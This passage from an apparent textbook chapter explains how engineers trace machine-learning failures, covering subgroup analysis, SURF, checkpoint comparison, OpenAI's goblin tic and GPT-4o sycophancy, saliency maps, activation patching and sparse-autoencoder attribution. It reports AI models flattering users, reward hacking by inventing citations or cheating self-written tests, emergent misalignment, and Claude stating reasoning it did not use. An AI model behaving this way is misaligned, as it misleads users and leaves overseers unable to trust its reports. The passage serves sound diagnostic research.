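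Such comparisons can mislead when the groups send different requests. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of questions about returns wrong and 1% of all others. If returns questions grow from 10% to 30% of the traffic after Christmas, the overall error rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7%, although the model hasn't changed. To avoid blaming a new version for such a rise, engineers compare error rates within each topic, or send the same set of prompts to both versions. Groups can also look unusual by chance. If engineers test 200 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, they can expect about ten false alarms, so they should check any suspicious group on new requests.

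### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Often the logs don't contain the feature that matters. Singla and colleagues built a tool called Barlow to look for it in photographs, and tried it on ResNet-50, the image classifier that D'Amour's team also used in its study of random seeds. Barlow works in five steps:

1. It takes all the photographs of one class, such as purses, and marks the ones the classifier got wrong.
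2. It runs them through a second network and records the activations in the layer just before the output. This second network has learned to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input. Activations in such networks more often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a buckle or a patch of water.
3. It keeps the 20 activations that carry the most information about whether the classifier failed.
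4. It fits a small decision tree, which separates failures from successes with at most three yes/no questions about those activations.
5. It keeps the groups with a high error rate and high coverage, and shows engineers example photographs with heatmaps of the areas that drive the activation.

The classifier got 30.9% of the purses wrong. It got 41.8% wrong among photographs that barely activated the buckle feature, and these accounted for 64% of all the errors. They therefore made up about 47% of the purses, and the error rate for the rest was about 21%. The classifier was about twice as likely to be wrong when no buckle was visible.

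The missing buckle may not cause the errors. Photographs without a buckle could also tend to be darker or show the purse from behind, and Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Editing the buckle out of some photographs would directly test whether its absence causes errors. When the team showed Barlow's results to 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, the practitioners' most popular plan was to collect more data. That would help if a shortage of photographs of purses without buckles had caused the errors, but Barlow can't establish whether it did.

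Newer tools apply the same idea to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) converts each failure into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and looks for dense clusters. A language model then describes each cluster, using typical failures from its middle and others from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar case that the tested model got right, to help show which difference matters.

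A language model can write a plausible description of almost any set of failures, so the description needs to be tested. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which groups agent failures, accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Groups without such a description stay unresolved. The researchers then test the accepted descriptions on withheld failures.

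The same failures can be grouped in several sensible ways. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors by the skill the model lacked, whereas an engineer might sort them by the instruction that triggered them. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) cautions that there is no hidden true classification to recover. The most useful group for repair is a set of failures that a single change could fix.

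### Growing a group from one failure

An engineer who has only one example of a fault can search for more with SURF, a tool described in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). SURF needs a written description of the fault, such as "contradicts a user who is right", and a long list of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or demanding a yes/no answer.

In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt with all of them. SURF typically produces 360 prompts and sends them to the model under test. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it. An attribute that occurs in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 gets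 a weight of 240, and SURF is more likely to draw it in the next round. After five to fifteen rounds, the search usually settles on a few combinations that reliably produce the fault.

SURF found that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes contradicted users without reason. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, the model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Of the 75 prompts that SURF returned for unwarranted contradictions, 52% produced one in Haiku 4.5 and 9% in the larger Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these percentages don't show how often users encountered them. To check that the prompts weren't isolated cases, the researchers reworded the best 45 from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate fell only slightly and generally remained in the tens of percent.

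A companion tool searches the training data for the same pattern. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal words. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

### Dating the change

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Engineers can run a group of failing prompts on old checkpoints to find out when the failures began. If a fault appeared at one point and stayed, they can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough for 100 checkpoints. But many faults develop gradually, and then engineers need to measure the failure rate at many checkpoints.

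*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 from before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. During DPO, the model's use of bold type rose from 1.1 to 6.1 times per response, and the length of its replies to greetings such as "Hello" rose from 20 to about 34 tokens.

The date narrows the search, but a training stage changes many things at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its own comparisons of public checkpoints observational for this reason. A late stage may also amplify a habit that an earlier one introduced. Murray and colleagues found that, during supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 picked up a tendency to answer certain maths problems with Python code it couldn't run, and that later reinforcement learning on maths didn't remove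 it.

Checkpoints are especially weak evidence about which reward signal caused a habit. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open checkpoints, some saved after pretraining and others after later stages. Overall, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. One explanation is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score while doing worse at what the score is meant to measure. Raters may have liked answers with many citations and not checked them.

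Naboulsi then kept the weights fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented citations in the later checkpoints but not in the earlier ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Reward hacking would produce this result, but so would instruction following, because the later training stages also teach models to follow instructions, including requests for citations. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show which explanation is correct.

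### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd habit in its models to a reward signal. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words didn't seem common enough to be alarming, and the company did not pursue the matter for some months.

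GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. This time OpenAI split the traffic by the personality that users could select for ChatGPT. One option, called "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By the formula above,

(0.667/0.025) / (0.333/0.975) ≈ 78,

so an average response in the Nerdy setting contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response outside it.

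A ratio of 78 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still a correlation. Users chose the setting themselves, and people who want a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. The setting also added a prompt that told the model to be playful, which could lead it to mention goblins without any fault in training. The setting also can't explain all the mentions, since a third came from users who hadn't selected it.

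OpenAI next examined the reward signals. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

This is stronger evidence than the traffic figures, because both outputs answered the same problem, so topic can't explain the difference in scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word itself. Engineers could test this without training a model by replacing only "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again. If the score stayed the same, penalising the word wouldn't address the cause, and the model might adopt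 some other playful tic.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs produced with the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI had to explain the other third of the mentions. It measured how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without that prompt, and found that the two rates had increased by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate doubled with the prompt, it roughly doubled without it too, though from a much lower level.

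The same weights produce both kinds of output, so a reward given under one prompt can change behaviour under another. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but another part of training that affected both conditions could also have caused it.

Controlled experiments show that such spread happens and that it depends on the prompt used in training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the goblins as a motivation and describes fine-tuning small models to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message). Llama-3.1-8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. The habit spread much less when the training prompt described a playful mentor, which is closer to the Nerdy prompt. In that case, the rate was 61.9 percentage points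 higher under the training prompt than under others.

Those models learned from demonstrations, whereas the goblins came from a reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write code. The grader accepted any program that passed tests the model had written itself. The model never exploited this before training. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. So a reward given under one prompt can affect behaviour under others, at least in a small model.

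Something similar happened with Beam, a much larger model with 501 billion weights. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which it sometimes had to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added penalties for these questions to another reward, and they became less frequent.

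OpenAI also describes a second route by which the goblins could have spread. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward makes goblins more common in the outputs, some end up in the fine-tuning examples, and training on those examples makes the model more likely to mention goblins even without the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search did not establish how much these examples contributed to the spread.

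OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the Codex prompt. A team that had looked only at user settings would have considered the problem solved in March.

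### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had traced a more serious change in a model's behavior to its rewards, with much less evidence. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had seen enough of this behavior to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

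OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

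Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while two new signals each give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on new signals | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% on one | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 20% on each | 0.64 | 0.66 |

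With either new signal alone, training still favours honesty. With both, it favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used, so a model that has learned to please users will do well on them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

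Restoring the old version confirmed that the update introduced the fault, but did not show which part of the update caused it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of rewards on the same task, as it later did for the goblins.

### What retraining would add

To test the goblin explanation directly, OpenAI would have to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the habit grew, using the same data and settings but leaving out the Nerdy reward. If the reward was the cause, mentions of goblins should stay rare both with and without the Nerdy prompt. If they increased anyway, something else in the training was responsible. The experiment would need several runs with the reward and several without, because results can vary with the random seed.

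It would also have to separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs. This takes four versions of the training: with both, with the reward alone, with the reused outputs alone, and with neither. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, we couldn't tell how much each had mattered. The company has published no figures for a model retrained without the reward. For GPT-4o, covering every combination of the three changes OpenAI names would take eight versions.

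Researchers have run experiments of this kind on smaller models. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) varied the weight of a reward term for playfulness during DPO, and the model became more playful as the weight increased. The same approach couldn't reduce sycophancy below its level before DPO, so some traits respond much less to the reward than others.

Murray and colleagues retrained models to test a suspected cause in the training data. Tülu 3 sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 examples that rejected false claims of the same form, such as one that asked when James Watt invented the airplane. Models trained on fewer of these examples rejected true claims less often, and adding examples that confirmed true claims also helped. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The experiment changed the suspected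 cause and measured both the error and the behaviour the examples were supposed to teach. OpenAI's account of the goblins reports neither step.

OpenAI could reasonably act without such an experiment. It had already retired the Nerdy personality, so it lost little by removing the reward, even if the explanation was partly wrong. The thumbs-up signal is a harder case because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Removing that signal based only on a correlation could make the model worse at responding to what users need.

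## Tracing the failure through the input and the network's computation

Changing an input takes far less work than retraining a model, so it makes sense to try that first and look inside the network only if it doesn't reveal the cause of the failure.

### Changing one detail of the input

Suppose a network that reads knee X-rays reports arthritis in a healthy knee, and the image has a small tag with the hospital's name in one corner. An engineer who suspects the tag can remove it and run the network again. If the answer changes to "healthy", the tag contributed to the error.

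Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a measurement. They add the tag to untagged images that the model assigns to some other class, then calculate the share that switch to the suspected class. They treat the model as dependent on the tag if more than 85% switch, and as independent if fewer than 10% do.

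An engineer can run the same test on text by replacing a name or rewording a sentence without changing the correct answer, then checking whether the model's answer changes. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) used attribution to choose which words to change, and found that the models it tested often relied too heavily on names and topic keywords.

Changing one detail can miss a real cause. For example, if two documents in the shop assistant's prompt both give the old 60-day limit, deleting either one leaves the answer wrong. The test can also suggest a false cause, since a network may react to a black rectangle over the tag only because its training images had no black rectangles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the input, and only if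 training covered that kind of change. Replacing the tag with another hospital's comes closer to this standard than blacking it out.

The test also takes many more runs on long inputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied failures on agent tasks whose inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. For an input of that length, removing each token in turn would take 12,374 runs, and removing every pair would take more than 76 million.

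### Gradient maps

Gradient-based attribution avoids most of these runs. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The same method can compute the slope of a chosen output with respect to every number in the input, in one backward pass through the network. For images, software usually displays these slopes as a heatmap, or saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would affect the output most.

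An input's contribution to the score depends on its value as well as its slope. In the three-weight model, score = 0.9*a* + 0.8*b* − 0.5*c*, the slopes are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 for every case. For the case (1.5, 0, 0), the second measurement has a slope of 0.8 but adds nothing to the score, because its value is 0. Multiplying each slope by its input gives the correct contributions of 1.35, 0 and 0.

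This multiplication is exact only if the slopes stay constant. Suppose the score for "arthritis" rises with the amount *x* of some cue but never exceeds 1, so that *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1). At *x* = 3 the slope is zero, so slightly reducing the cue would not change the score, but removing it entirely would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real input. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, the correct contribution. The result depends on the baseline, though, and people can disagree about what counts as a neutral X-ray or word.

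### Maps that barely depend on the model

Many saliency maps look convincing because they outline the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps after each step. By the end, the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

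Maps of the plain gradient differed between the trained network and the random one, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses slopes at a late layer instead of at the input. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for both. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and has no trained weights.

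With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer changed almost immediately, which someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the answer.

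*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the images. The researchers put two objects in each image and trained networks to label only one of them. On this task, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be informative on other images. The tests are still in use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes at least one of them in its checklist for researchers who publish attributions. But a pass shows only that the map depends on the model, which is a weak requirement for a method meant to find the cause of an error.

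### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can test it directly, so maps would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined whether maps can do this, using networks trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three.

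When an image contained the tag, maps from the networks that relied on it highlighted it, but maps from networks that ignored it often did too. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence of a fault. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

The researchers compared maps from faulty and sound networks on images without the cue, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps did not clearly indicate a fault. Most of the maps they measured for the tag were only weakly similar by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ somewhat. But an engineer with one suspect network has no sound copy to compare it with.

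The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only a faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who saw saliency maps but weren't warned about possible cues gave it a median of 3, which suggests that they doubted the classifier but didn't reject it. Even after a warning, the only people who rejected it, with a median of 2, were those using a different method, which measures how much the network depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) judged some explanation methods more favourably, so the dispute is about how many of them fail. For known and visible cues, both the maps and the direct test work, and the direct test is easier to interpret.

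### The model's stated reasoning

Engineers can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. But the same network produces these explanations and the answer, and the explanations may be wrong too.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes examples in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. In another, the last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested a final answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value that would lead to 4.

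The researchers checked that the model had worked backwards by varying the suggested answer, and the written steps changed to reach each new one. The model was also given a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, and it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. Engineers can run this test on any model without access to its activations.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explanations by whether they help a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. It concludes that they do, but some explanations cited a detail that had no effect on the answer, and others omitted a detail that demonstrably affected it. If a model says it chose arbitrarily, researchers would have to sample many answers to confirm this, because one altered question isn't enough.

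The reason a model gives for its answer is best used to choose which detail of the input to change first. If the answer is still wrong after a document the model cited is removed, that document was either irrelevant or only part of the cause.

### Activation patching

Activation patching applies the same kind of test to values inside the network. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. Lindsey's team used a pair that can illustrate it: "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin", and the same sentence with Oakland, which leads to "Sacramento". The procedure has four steps:

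1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt and record by how much the score for "Austin" exceeds the score for "Sacramento".
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and one word, replace the activations with those from the Oakland run.
4. Record the difference again, and repeat for other layers and words.

Suppose "Austin" leads by 4 points on the Dallas prompt and trails by 4 on the Oakland prompt. If a patch leaves "Austin" trailing by 2 on the Dallas prompt, it has moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. The patched location therefore carries much of the information that separates the two prompts. To debug a wrong answer, engineers would pair the failing prompt with a nearly identical one that works, but Tan and colleagues point out that such pairs are often hard to construct for real failures.

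Patching one part of the network may change nothing if another part can also produce the answer, as with the two outdated documents. Testing every combination of *n* components takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for 20 components.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a ranking of the components. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-ranked components largely unchanged, and moves the others towards their values from the second prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer as well as possible. Because many components change together, the ranking can reflect how they interact.

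The method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of a public benchmark for finding the important components, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. The scale has no upper limit, and Arora and colleagues note that a random ranking earns about 0.25, so the ratio of the two scores has no simple meaning. The benchmark also uses short, tidy tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions, on models with at most 8 billion weights.

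### Attribution graphs

Knowing that a fault lies in layer 15 at the seventh word doesn't tell an engineer what the network computed there. Single activations are hard to read because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore build a map of the computation from more readable units. They proceed as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate parts of each layer of the original, using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
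2. They run a prompt and add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original. The corrections have no readable meaning.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the score of the chosen output token. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows.
4. They remove the weakest points and arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
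5. They suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the graph describes the imitation, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the intermediate step, although it also had a shortcut.

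### A wrong citation traced

Lindsey's team used the method on a wrong answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who didn't write that famous paper. It answered that it couldn't name a paper with confidence when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

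The team had already studied how the model declines questions about unknown people. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. When the model recognises a famous name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features. If the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

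In the Karpathy case, some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model had recognised the name, and by the researchers' account this activated the features. When they tested this, strongly suppressing the features eventually made the model decline the Karpathy question, and activating them made it invent a paper for Batson.

This diagnosis would affect the repair. An engineer who saw only the wrong citation might add a correct list of Karpathy's papers to the training data. If the model confuses recognising a name with knowing a person's work, that list would not fix the same error for other well-known researchers.

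The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another.

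The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is their own judgement, and they chose the published cases from the successes. They say that even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the computation. An experienced reader usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and testing it takes longer. That may be reasonable for an error that affects many users, but it is too slow for routine complaints.

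### Latent attribution

Tracing one answer in detail is less useful when engineers want to know what a group of failures has in common. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) looks for internal causes shared by many bad answers. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation of one layer as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These directions, called latents, often have a meaning people can understand.

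Take one bad answer. Let *L* be the loss for that answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The vector **a** holds the activations at one token of the prompt, and **ā** is the average of such vectors over a large set of prompts. If **d** is the direction of a latent, **a** · **d** measures how much of that latent is present. To find out how much the latent contributed, the researchers would replace that amount with its average, **ā** · **d**, and see how much the loss rises:

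Δ*L* = *L*(with **ā** · **d**) − *L*(with **a** · **d**).

A large rise means the bad answer has become much less probable, so the latent had been promoting it. But the autoencoder has about 2 million latents, and each would need its own run.

Calculus provides an estimate for all of them at once. For a small change, the rise in the loss is roughly the slope times the change. If **g** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the slope along the latent's direction is **g** · **d**. The change is the new amount minus the old, (**ā** − **a**) · **d**. Multiplying the two and reversing the order of the subtraction gives the attribution:

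δ = −(**g** · **d**)((**a** − **ā**) · **d**).

One backward pass gives **g**, and the rest is multiplication. Consider two latents:

| | Slope, **g** · **d** | Amount above average, (**a** − **ā**) · **d** | Attribution, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Latent B | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The gradient shows how much more likely the bad answer would become if a latent were more active. Ranking by gradient alone would put B first, because adding a unit of B would lower the loss four times as much as adding a unit of A. But B was barely active, so it did little to produce this answer. A was strongly active, and its attribution, which estimates how much it contributed to the answer, is ten times as large as B's.

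The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between the actual and the average amount. It fails on a plateau, such as min(*x*, 1) at *x* = 3, because the gradient there is zero. Integrated gradients can help here too.

A latent may also score highly because it promotes any answer to the prompt, good or bad. To remove such effects, the researchers sample a bad and a good answer to the same prompt, subtract one attribution from the other, and average the difference over many pairs. The attributions of latents that matter equally to both answers then largely cancel out.

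### Two behaviours with the same leading latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied this to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The model had also begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers to select the 100 latents whose attribution differed most. Many of these latents had readable associations with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

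The researchers tested the selected latents by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model generates text. They suppressed each latent in the faulty model and activated it in a separate model without the fault, and GPT-5 graded the answers. For many of the latents, suppression reduced the bad behaviour in the faulty model or activation caused it in the other.

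Their second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 148 pairs and again took the top 100 latents. In both cases, the 100 latents selected by attribution included more that could change the behaviour, and had a larger average effect, than the 100 whose activation differed most between the faulty model and the separate model. Attribution also needs only the faulty model to select latents, so engineers can use it when they have no earlier version for comparison.

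The same latent ranked first in both cases. The researchers named it "provocative" because it was most active on heated political argument. Activating it increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second, more than activating any other latent they tested. This suggests that two complaints can share an internal cause even when users see no connection between them. However, steering shows only that the latent can produce both behaviours, and its contribution to each original answer is still an estimate.

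*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) compared several methods of attributing outputs to latents. The methods' scores agreed with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but agreed poorly with the steering test, which measured the effects of changing the latents. The steering test was essential because agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that either is right.

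Xie also tested pairs of texts that differed only in emotional wording. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at finding added wording and 0.520 at detecting that wording was missing, so these methods may overlook failures caused by something missing from the input. Xie's study is a preprint by one independent researcher and needs replication.

### How many real failures these methods explain

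To test how attribution performs on failures that weren't chosen for being interesting, Tan and colleagues collected wrong answers on four standard benchmarks from two small open models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. For each failure, four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The team then looked for an alternative token that would have led to the correct answer.

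Layer-by-layer attribution explains why the wrong token scored higher than the alternative. It divides the difference between the two scores among the values in the last layer according to their contributions, then divides each share among the values in the layer before, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

In one case, the smaller model was told to write a travel plan without commas but put a comma after "halls". The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did too little to suppress the comma, whereas in the larger model the same word clearly counted against it. A plain gradient map of the error highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean" instead of "commas". Across all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that a relevant part of the prompt had too little effect.

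When the map of the input didn't explain an error, the researchers built a graph of how the shares moved between layers. In one such case, the model should have started its answer with an angle bracket but instead repeated the word "First" from the instructions. The bracket had more influence in the middle layers, but "First" overtook it in the later ones.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis | Result for the analysed failures |
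|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | The input map explained most |
| Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | The input map explained most |
| Programming | 270 | 19.6% | The input map explained most |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | Many remained unexplained even with graphs |

Across 57 failures in instruction following, programming and mathematics, the input map explained 34, or 60%. The graphs explained some of the other 23, but neither method explained the rest, which were especially common in mathematics. In one of those, the model calculated that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 but got the next digit wrong. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such an error would require tracing individual activations, which their graphs combine into totals.

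These results cover only the failures that the team could analyse. On the agent tasks, explaining every one of those would have accounted for just 17% of all the failures collected. Failures usually could not be analysed because no single alternative token would have corrected the answer. This ruled out about two thirds of the failures in instruction following and agent tasks, and more than a third in the other two groups. When an agent follows a bad plan for thirty steps, for example, there may be no single token whose replacement would fix the result.

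Whether a failure counts as explained is also partly a matter of opinion. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators assigned the same category to between 47% and 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the programming failures.

The researchers also checked the input maps by masking the highest-ranked tokens until the model stopped preferring the wrong output token. In a sample of 60 failures, this always succeeded and took an average of 1.7 tokens, compared with a 96.7% success rate and 3.7 tokens for plain gradients. This is good evidence that the better maps find words that matter to the error. However, the model might still make a different mistake after masking, and a user's request may make no sense without the masked words.

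### Where the fault is and where to repair it

The best place to repair a network can differ from the place where tracing locates the fault. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used a form of activation patching to find the layers that carried a fact, then edited the weights of various layers to change it. The size of the patching effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how well an edit there worked.

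One reason is that patching changes activations during a single run, while an edit changes weights that the network uses for every input. In the three-weight model, too, lowering the third weight repaired the error, even though attribution would not trace the error to that weight.

In a larger example, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines latents that became less active in models misaligned by fine-tuning on bad advice. The latent with the largest drop is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Raising its activity again brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But suppressing many of the latents that worked best for repair caused little misalignment in the original model. An engineer who searched only for latents that cause misalignment could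 have missed them.

Tan and colleagues found that the decisive changes in their graphs usually occurred late in the network, with medians between layers 20 and 26 of a 28-layer model. They recommend that engineers repair the last six to eight layers, but they didn't try any repairs. Given what Hase and colleagues found, those layers are a reasonable place to start, but engineers should compare repairs there with repairs elsewhere before choosing one.

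## Tracing the failure to training data

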